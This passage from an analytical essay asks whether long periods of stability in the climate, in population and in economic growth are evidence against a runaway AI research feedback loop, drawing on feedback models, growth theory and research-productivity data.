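Here λ is the net feedback at the pre-industrial temperature. It is negative, so the planet loses more heat as it warms. If a is positive, each further degree adds less to that heat loss than the last. The equation then has no solution when F exceeds λ²/4a, so no amount of warming restores the balance.

One example uses λ = −1.17, the average for a group of climate models, and a = 0.058, the value from one particular model. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, and the planet warms by 3 to 4 °C, which would look normal. The limit is 5.9 watts per square metre, or about 1.6 doublings, so a second doubling exceeds it and the temperature jumps. An observer who measured the response to the first doubling and assumed a constant gain would expect the second to cause the same amount of warming.

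The equation can't show how far the jump would go. Other terms, which are small at first, could stop it after a few degrees or prevent it altogether. The value chosen for a is also near the high end of the range from climate models, about −0.04 to 0.06. But those models may be a biased sample. In one experiment described by Bloch-Johnson and colleagues, the experimenters disregarded the 20% of model versions that had not regained stability 70 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide. If modellers treat runaways as faults, the models they keep will look more stable than the evidence requires. This selection effect resembles the one that might affect survivors of a catastrophe.

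Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021) later compared 14 more complex models in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*. Their comparison involved fewer free choices. Thirteen of the models warmed more per doubling as carbon dioxide increased, mainly because feedbacks strengthened with warming. In six models, this strengthening added at least 3 °C to the warming from three doublings.

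Caballero and Huber had already found a sharper change in a model of the hot climate of about 50 million years ago. Once the global average temperature passed 23 °C, tropical cloud cover fell and the response to each unit of extra heating roughly doubled. They concluded that studying past warm climates might not narrow forecasts for the next few centuries, because even a perfect measurement of the response in a past climate could be wrong for ours.

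The geological evidence is mixed on whether climate sensitivity varies with the climate. *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse* (Anagnostou, John and colleagues, 2020) supports the idea that it does. Judd and colleagues found no robust sign of this in nearly half a billion years, though averaging over long periods and including slow feedbacks could hide a change in the fast ones. Their record still limits how bad the effect can be, because the Earth spent more than 40% of that time above 25 °C, beyond the threshold in Caballero and Huber's model, and did not run away. The gain may well rise in a hotter world, but a rise past 1 that led to a Venus-like state would need some condition that those hot periods lacked.

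### Soil carbon and the tipping elements

Warming also affects how much carbon dioxide the land and sea absorb. Microbes in warmer soil break down organic matter faster and release more carbon dioxide, which warms the planet further. Two effects oppose this loop. Plants grow faster when the air holds more carbon dioxide, and the ocean dissolves some of the excess. *Conditions for Instability in the Climate-Carbon Cycle System* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, August 2025) examines the conditions under which the loop would overcome these effects.

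One model of the carbon loop tracks five quantities: the temperatures of the upper and deep ocean, and the carbon in the land, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. At current carbon dioxide levels, the system becomes unstable, so that a small disturbance grows instead of fading, only if climate sensitivity exceeds about 11 °C, or about 6 °C if extra carbon dioxide doesn't help plants grow. A few recent climate models have sensitivities close to 6 °C, but the corrected estimate from past climates has a 90% upper limit of 4.0 °C. The carbon loop therefore appears to be well within the stable range, although the model leaves out shifts in vegetation and the effect of temperature on the ocean's carbon uptake.

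Clarke and colleagues found that this system becomes more stable as carbon dioxide rises. An earlier study, which treated the ocean less realistically, had found the opposite. At the ice-age level of 190 parts per million, a climate sensitivity of 4.5 °C would be enough to make the system unstable if plants gained nothing from extra carbon dioxide. If Clarke and colleagues are right, the ice ages tested this loop under harsher conditions than today's, and ice cores covering 800,000 years show no carbon runaway. The past would then be informative for the same reason as cosmic rays were in the collider case, because nature had already run a harsher test, although past changes pushed the loop more slowly.

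A globally stable climate can still have many regional tipping points. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues listed 16 parts of the climate system that could tip, and judged that six, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, would probably do so between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 scientists, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. It put that point at about 1.2 °C (range 1 to 1.5 °C), and warming had reached about 1.4 °C. Most of these changes would destroy an ecosystem or raise the sea for centuries without starting self-sustaining global warming, so the absence of a global runaway is poor evidence about what will happen to a reef.

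### Slow recovery as a warning

Fermi could measure how close his pile was to the threshold because he knew how the neutron count depended on the gain. Climate scientists sometimes try to estimate how close a system is to a tipping point from how quickly it recovers after small disturbances. Near a tipping point, the effects that restore the old state only slightly outweigh the ones that push the system away from it, so recovery takes longer. Mathematicians call this critical slowing down. For a simple loop with gain g, the recovery time is proportional to 1/(1 − g), so recovery takes five times as long at a gain of 0.9 as at 0.5.

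Nobody needs to disturb the system deliberately, because weather does so all the time. Suppose that a fraction φ of any deviation is left after each year, and that random shocks of the same average size keep arriving. The deviation in one year then resembles the one before, with a correlation of φ, and its variance settles at

σ²/(1 − φ²),

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. Researchers therefore look for fluctuations that become both larger and more persistent.

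The method has had some success with past climate shifts. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues examined eight abrupt shifts, including the end of the green Sahara, and found that fluctuations had slowed down before every one. But they had chosen records that they knew contained a shift. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated a system that was not approaching any threshold, picked out the rare runs in which it switched state by chance, and often found apparent warning signals in them. A researcher who studies only systems that tipped can therefore mistake such signals for evidence that the shift was predictable.

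False alarms have other causes too. Bigger shocks raise the variance even if recovery hasn't slowed, and a change of instruments can raise the measured variance. Short records make false alarms more likely. With 50 yearly measurements and a true φ of 0.9, the estimate of φ has a typical error of about 0.06. That is more than the difference between 0.9 and 0.95, which is enough to double the time a disturbance takes to fade.

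Estimates of when a climate system will tip can vary widely, as they do for the Atlantic circulation. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used warning signals in sea temperatures to forecast, with 95% confidence, that it would collapse between 2025 and 2095. The following year Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues did similar calculations with different datasets and ways of filling gaps in the data, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The signals may still be a reason to worry about the Atlantic, but they can't be used to predict when the circulation would collapse.

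Misses are just as important. A large enough random shock can push a system over a threshold it was not approaching, without recovery times lengthening first. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked for warnings before the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, found none, and concluded that chance had probably triggered them. A fast push can also cause a miss, because the system may cross the threshold before it has gone through enough fluctuations for anyone to measure how quickly they fade.

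### What carries over to AI

To judge whether a past climate tested present conditions, climate scientists ask whether carbon dioxide was as high as it is now, how fast it rose, what else was different, and whether the feedback was as strong. The Pliocene is a useful warning for anyone who cites the history of science as evidence against an AI runaway, because its carbon dioxide level matched today's and it still gave a misleading estimate of the feedback gain.

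The climate method of comparing a response with the push behind it also applies to AI, where it means measuring how much extra progress follows from a given increase in AI's contribution to research.

Two of the reasons for confidence about the climate are missing for AI. One is physics. A warming planet must radiate more heat until something blocks the heat's escape, and scientists can calculate the strength of this effect without evidence from past climates. AI research has no known law of that kind. Good ideas may become harder to find, but how quickly is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of research.

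The climate and AI also differ in the number of trials. The climate has passed through hot and cold states for billions of years, under many arrangements of continents and levels of carbon dioxide. At least twice, runaway cooling covered the planet in ice, so scientists have examples of failure as well as stability. AI systems have contributed substantially to AI research for only a few years, and the systems, the funding and the number of researchers have all changed during that time.

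Critical slowing down is also hard to apply to AI, because it requires a system that returns to a resting state after a disturbance, and AI capability has been rising. An analyst could measure deviations from the trend instead, but a new model or a surge of investment may change the trend itself, and a few years of irregular releases provide very few deviations.

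## Economic growth before and after the Industrial Revolution

For most of history, people invented things but their living standards hardly changed. Galor and Weil (1997) collect estimates of income and wages in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. Income per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500. Real wages in England were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, and real wages in China were lower at the end of the eighteenth century than at the start of the first century.

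Over the nineteenth century, the growth of income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year. Someone in 1700 who knew the figures up to that date could have argued very confidently from past stability that no such rise would happen. Inventions had been helping people make further inventions for millennia without making people richer, so any feedback loop would seem to have had enough time to show.

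Part of the mistake was looking at income. Before 1800, better technology mostly increased population rather than income per person. The potato let Ireland's population grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine without raising living standards. Chinese farmers got high yields per acre but still lived near subsistence.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this fact. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with output,

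Y = AN^α,

where N is the number of people, A is the level of technology, and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as the population grows. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population rises when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. The population therefore settles where income equals that level. Better technology raises the number of people the land can support but leaves each of them as poor as before:

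growth rate of N = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α).

If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The other half of the loop runs from people to ideas. Inventing a plough costs the same whether ten people will use it or ten million, and one farmer's use of the idea does not stop another from using it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast:

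growth rate of A = cN,

where c measures how inventive one person is. Substituting this into the first growth equation gives

growth rate of N = cN/(1 − α).

So the larger the population, the faster its percentage growth. The growth exponent is 2, which produces the same hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, but with an economic mechanism to explain it.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that a constant number of inventors would produce ever slower percentage growth. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to N^α, or about N^(2/3), and the growth exponent is 5/3. Diminishing returns slow growth, but it still accelerates because each improvement also brings more inventors. Anyone who argues from diminishing returns against a runaway therefore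 also has to say whether the number of researchers can increase as technology improves.

### A million years of population, and four regions

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to 1,000,000 BC, when early humans were already making tools. The table gives some of these estimates. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next one in his full series.

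| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across all 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Three other published series gave similar or steeper slopes.

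The pattern is much less obvious in the years before 1700, the period an observer at that time could have looked back on. On these estimates, the population grew faster between 1000 and 500 BC than in any later period before AD 1000. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death then interrupted growth for two centuries. The acceleration appears only in very long averages. The population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. At the second rate, it takes about 950 years to double.

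Kremer's other test compares how far isolated regions advanced, rather than growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four had started with similar technology and population density, the largest region would have had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus sailed.

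| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24.

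The regions differed in soil, climate, and the plants and animals that people could domesticate, as well as in size, which weakens this evidence. The model also predicts far too few people in the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if people are about six times as inventive as the world population series implies. So the comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its strength.

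If Kremer is even roughly right, Tasmania counts against premise 2, which said that a runaway had time to show. In his model, the Tasmanians had the same loop and the same inventiveness as everyone else, but 11,500 years of it would have raised their population by less than 1%. A Tasmanian sceptic could have taken this long stability as evidence that the loop would not lead to runaway growth, a conclusion that was false in Europe and Asia.

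### A resting state that disappears

In Kremer's loop, growth accelerates all the time, though imperceptibly at first. In Galor and Weil's model, the economy stays in a resting state for a very long time and then leaves it without any change in the equations.

Parents in this model decide how many children to have and how much to educate them. When technology barely changes, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worthwhile and parents choose none. Schooling becomes worthwhile only when technology improves faster than a threshold rate. How fast technology improves depends in turn on how many people there are and how educated they are.

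While the population is small, the economy has only one steady state, with no schooling and very slow technological progress. Population growth absorbs the gains, so income per person stays flat. As the population grows, a second steady state with schooling and rapid progress becomes possible, but the economy stays in the first. Eventually the population is so large that, even without schooling, technology improves fast enough for parents to begin educating their children, and the first steady state no longer exists. Educated children improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable still, until the economy settles into the steady state with rapid growth.

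Galor and Weil call the state of the economy before the take-off a "pseudo steady state", and it would have looked very stable. When the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, the survivors had more land each, so wages rose. Population growth then picked up, which in the model brings wages back down. The plague tested only the balance between people and land, though an observer could easily have taken such a recovery as proof that the economy would always return to where it had been. The take-off came from the feedback loop between schooling and technology, and the deaths would only have postponed it.

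The model shows that the same rules can produce both a long quiet period and a sudden take-off. It is weaker evidence about what actually happened, because Galor and Weil chose equations that would produce a threshold. English schooling fits their account only loosely. People born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of school and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1, so most of the rise came after industrialisation was well under way.

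### Doubts about the early numbers

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel says he thinks estimates of early world population are too poor to support Kremer's curve. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that the best of the newer archaeological data he examined was, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but sees almost no evidence that this acceleration continued an older trend.

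Agreement between Kremer's dataset and others doesn't settle the matter by itself. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the main series share data. Angus Maddison's estimates for years before 1500 draw heavily on the same atlas that Kremer used, and Brad De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's population figures.

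Kremer anticipated some of this criticism. He argued that early growth rates were so small that even a large proportional error in them is small in absolute terms. He also argued that random errors should hide the pattern, not create it, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. Neither point helps if the figures are guesses that share a bias. However, Kremer noted that the atlas's compilers seemed to believe in bursts of growth followed by plateaus, not steady acceleration.

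In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reported fitting a curve to only the population data up to 1700. His estimate of how strongly the growth rate depends on population ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. A value of 0 means exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model implies a value of 1. On this analysis, even an observer in 1700 with all of today's population estimates could not have ruled out a constant growth rate.

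Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with arithmetic. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it 13,000 times larger, which is far more than anyone believes. So growth must have sped up. But he conceded that this conclusion depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is not so implausible. Even so, this arithmetic is worth more than the regression, since it relies on only a few rough numbers.

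Garfinkel favours the alternative view that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways. Farmers could accumulate tools and animals that wandering foragers could not keep, and industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He cites as an example the historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries of one another, even if historians can't fully explain why.

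More recent work by Yakovenko lies between these positions. He finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, and that growth then accelerated mildly until a jump around 1700. If the older pattern had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion. This fits a weak feedback loop that something later strengthened, although his early data are uncertain too. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the evidence for acceleration "reasonable (though ambiguous)", which is about as strong a description as the evidence supports.

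The observer in 1700 was wrong under either account, but for different reasons. If Kremer is right, premise 2 failed because the loop was already running but had not had time to produce a visible take-off. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off break, the old economy may have had no loop strong enough for a take-off. In that case, premise 4 failed because the future lay outside the tested range. Garfinkel's account still supports scepticism about AI more than Kremer's does, since a single break gives less reason to expect another. But the economist Robin Hanson, who described history as a series of separate growth modes, extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles within days or weeks.

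### Roodman's random histories

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes chance in the growth equation, so that a shock in one century changes the starting point for the next. Its data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimate for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

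In simplified form, his equation says

growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is gross world product, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ covers steady gains or losses from outside the loop. Growth accelerates if B is above 0. In the companion technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the terms of the earlier growth equation, this is a growth exponent of about 1.55.

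Roodman then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. Of the 20 he plotted, one exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion date was 1527, so a loop of this strength had about a 50% chance of running for its first 11,500 years without an explosion. Someone who began with even odds that such a loop existed, and learned only that nothing had exploded by 1527, should have lowered the probability to one in three. The calculation is partly circular, because Roodman estimated the loop's strength from data that include the modern take-off. But it shows that even a very long record without an explosion can be weak evidence against a loop that is slow and whose timing depends on luck.

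When it starts from 2019 instead, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with almost no chance of avoiding one. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, and his checks show where the model goes wrong. For a series of dates, he fitted it only to earlier data and compared its predictions with what happened next. If the model were right, the actual values would have been spread evenly across the predicted range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulations, and the four values since 1990 were all low. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, as Garfinkel argues, and growth over the last 50 years has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

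Roodman leaves open whether this slowdown is permanent or a pause that might last a century. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he also accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes and that those episodes may all be in the past. His equation can't be used to tell a pause from a permanent end, because it has a single quantity that drives its own growth and doesn't represent the separate parts of that feedback, which may have stopped working.

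### Why the acceleration stopped

The link between better technology and faster population growth did break. Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately, but people can have only so many children. As technology improves faster and faster, population growth eventually can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, higher income at first leads to more surviving children. Above a certain income, it leads to fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on each child's education. Population growth then falls even though technology continues to improve.

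This shift to smaller families is the demographic transition. In England, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century, according to Galor and Weil. Across Western Europe, population growth made up 40% of the growth in total output from 1820 to 1870 but only 20% from 1929 to 1990. World population growth has halved since its peak around 1970. Galor and Weil attribute the change to faster technological progress, which made education more valuable, while Kremer attributes it to higher income. In both explanations, the loop breaks because more output no longer produces more people, although more people still produce more ideas and more ideas still raise output.

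Kremer also showed that the equation for ideas need not have changed. He found values for it that fit both periods:

dA/dt = cN^1.2 A^0.4.

While technology limits the population, the model gives hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent of 2. If the population instead grows at a steady 1% a year for reasons unrelated to technology, technology eventually grows at a steady 2% a year. With ideas equally hard to find, growth can therefore be explosive or steady, depending on whether more output leads to more researchers. Kremer chose the model's values to match these two patterns, so the fit doesn't test the model. But the model does imply that steady modern growth is weak evidence about what would happen if more output led to more researchers.

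This history gives sceptics some support. The best-documented acceleration in human affairs ended long before it reached any physical limit, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* observes that the most plausible growth models, in which ideas get harder to find, correctly imply no acceleration since 1880. But these models also allow faster-than-exponential growth if more output once again leads to more people. People matter in the models only as a source of ideas, so anything else that output can buy and that produces ideas would have the same effect.

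## Steady modern growth despite more research and more automation

The economic record since about 1870 is good enough to test the argument from past stability. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. Over that time the country hired far more researchers and automated one kind of work after another. If either change had fed a loop that could run away, growth should have sped up, and it didn't. This is the sceptic's best case because economists can measure the research and automation as well as the growth that followed.

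In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which growth comes from research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write its central equation, which many later models share, as

(dA/dt)/A = αS,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Each researcher raises technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate for good. With S fixed, the growth exponent is exactly 1, so this economy sits right on the threshold. If the number of researchers keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential.

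According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research and development rose from about a quarter of 1% in 1950 to more than three quarters of 1% in 1993. The workforce also grew, so the number of researchers more than tripled. By Romer's equation, growth should have risen from 2% a year to more than 6%, but it stayed near 2%. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that evidence of this kind from industrialised countries contradicts Romer's prediction.

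This argument from past stability is sound. It concerns a single loop, in which existing knowledge helps people find new knowledge. The loop was running throughout, the research effort driving it more than tripled, and a tripling of economic growth would have been obvious. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, the economist Alwyn Young accepted that the prediction had failed but proposed a way to save part of the model. A larger economy makes more products, so its researchers spread out, and the number working on any one product may not rise. Romer's equation could then still hold for each product separately. Testing this required measuring research on individual products.

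### The research equation

Jones replaced Romer's equation with one in which ideas can get harder to find. In the notation that Cunningham and colleagues use, with a constant δ for the overall pace, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is the percentage rise in the yearly flow of new technology when L rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Romer's equation. If β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps researchers, but too little to keep percentage growth constant. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less as technology advances, even in absolute terms.

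With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so any positive β rules out a runaway driven by knowledge alone. To see how growth can nevertheless continue, divide both sides by A. The growth rate is then

g = δL^λ A^(−β).

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^β grows at the rate βg. The growth rate g stays constant only if the two keep pace, so λn = βg, and

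g = λn/β.

If g is higher than this, technology outpaces the supply of researchers and growth slows. If it is lower, growth speeds up. Economists call the resulting state, in which technology and output grow at constant rates, a balanced growth path. Kremer fitted an equation of the same form to both ancient and modern population growth, with λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

Suppose λ = 1, β = 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, so that technology grows by 2% a year. A government then doubles the number of researchers overnight, after which the number continues to grow by 4% a year. Technology growth jumps to 4%, then falls to 3% after ten years and 2.2% after 43. The level of technology ends up 41% higher than it would have been without the doubling. In Romer's model, growth would have stayed at 4% or more. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) explains that the size of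 a population affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. In the new equation, the effect is mostly on the level.

The ratio λ/β therefore matters more than either exponent alone. Growth theorists call this ratio the returns to research, r. A 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology by r%, or 0.5% in the example.

This kind of growth tends to be stable. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader model that also includes machines and research budgets. It proves that the economy returns to its balanced growth path from any starting point if existing knowledge helps research on balance and returns diminish strongly enough. If existing knowledge severely hinders research, growth can swing between bursts and slumps instead, though the paper presents this case as a stress test, not a description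 of a real economy.

But this stability depends on outside factors continuing to raise growth. Jones (1995) concluded that long-run growth depends on things his model takes as given, including population growth. If β is 2 and the number of researchers stops rising when growth is 2%, growth falls to 1% within 25 years and keeps falling. Some of the changes that supported modern US growth also can't continue forever. The share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993. The share of workers who do research can't keep tripling every 43 years either. So growth stayed at 2% partly because rising inputs happened to offset the declining effect of research on growth.

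### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

To measure how growth responds to research, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If Romer's equation holds for the whole economy or for a single product, research productivity there stays constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. Wages rise along with technology, so without this step research would seem to become less productive even in an economy that followed Romer's equation exactly. Dividing by income also gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

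For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while this growth rate fell somewhat. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

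The result was much the same for single products, which counts against Young's attempt to rescue Romer's equation. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by 35% a year, doubling about every two years. The chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or between 8-fold and 26-fold under other ways of counting the relevant spending. If Romer's equation had held for chips, the doubling time would have shrunk from two years to about six weeks.

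Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research on most of these crops grew much faster. Bloom and colleagues measured this research in two ways, one counting only the breeding and genetic modification of seeds and the other also including work on pesticides, herbicides and similar crop protection.

They calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which technology grew. For chips, this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The table's values come from the 2017 working paper, and those for crops cover 1969 to 2009.

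| Field | Rise in research effort | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
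| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |

Research productivity in chips fell steeply, but chips still have a very low β because chip density rose so quickly. The 18-fold increase in research effort was spread over about 21 doublings of density, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed to keep up the same pace by only about 15%. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of technology raises that number about tenfold (2^3.4), and for corn seeds about 150-fold. The 18-fold figure that Thorstad cites therefore comes from the field where ideas got harder to find most slowly relative to the progress made, apart from one measure of cotton.

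With λ set to 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, r is 5 for chips, about 0.3 for the whole economy and about 0.14 for corn seeds. If the true λ were lower, β would be lower in the same proportion and r would stay the same, because we can infer only their ratio from steady growth. The choice of what to measure matters more. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the cube root of its transistor count, β would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and r would drop from 5 to about 1.7.

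β can also change within one field. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life saved per published clinical trial. The figure rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. Among publicly traded companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, though their main sample left out any decade in which a company shrank.

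It is less certain how much of this reflects the difficulty of discovery. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so the 23-fold rise in effort accounts for most of the 41-fold fall in productivity, and research that achieved nothing would lower the figure just as much as harder problems would. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established companies may have shifted towards research that protects their market position. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. Either explanation would make 3.4 too high as a measure of how hard ideas are to find. The second objection applies less to transistor counts, since a chip has the same number of transistors however well it sells, and β is above 0 for transistor counts too.

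Bloom and colleagues published the final version in 2020, again concluding that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they look. Chollet lacked such data when he claimed that growing resources only offset growing difficulty. Their results support him, though the steady progress in these fields is mostly exponential, not linear. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2020 version to support their statement that the growth exponent, 1 − β, is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That is fair for corn, but for chips β is 0.2, so the exponent is 0.8, which is not far below 1.

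### Why automation did not speed growth up

A combine harvester replaces dozens of people who once threshed grain by hand, and typists and elevator operators have almost disappeared. Machines have taken over parts of research too. Computers do calculations that scientists used to do on paper, and AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins. If automating human work, including some research, were enough to speed up growth, growth should have risen at some point in the past 150 years.

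In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that explains how automation can coexist with steady growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on it. Producing anything takes many tasks, and having plenty of one is a poor substitute for having enough of another. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Output therefore depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, and people still do those tasks.

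In an extreme example, an economy has 100 workers and 100 tasks, and needs all the tasks in equal amounts. Machines do the automated tasks in unlimited quantity, and the workers divide themselves evenly among the rest, so output is the number of workers per remaining task. Nearly all the gains come from the last tasks to be automated. Automating two tasks raises output by only 2%, automating half of them doubles it, automating 90 multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 multiplies it by 100.

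Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year. Output grows by 2% a year while this continues. After 150 years, machines do 95% of the tasks and output is about 21 times larger, but growth is no faster than at the start. Fewer tasks are automated each year, but each one frees more workers relative to the tasks that are left, and these two effects cancel.

The result changes if machines take over a fixed two tasks a year. Output after t years is then 50/(50 − t), which is another hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2. Growth starts at 2%, is still only 2.5% after ten years, and reaches 20% after 45. It then rises without limit as machines take over the last tasks, a result that depends on assuming unlimited machines. Both cases have the same weak links, so whether growth stays steady or explodes depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear. An observer would learn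 little about that from the first ten years. Aghion and colleagues likewise noted that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti also explain why no single wave of automation caused a jump in growth. A company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity.

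They then calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines and people improved as they actually did. The US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of that growth therefore depended on continually automating new tasks.

The evidence for the 87% figure is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary. The general account depends less on that step, because most of it follows from weak links and from machines having improved faster than people.

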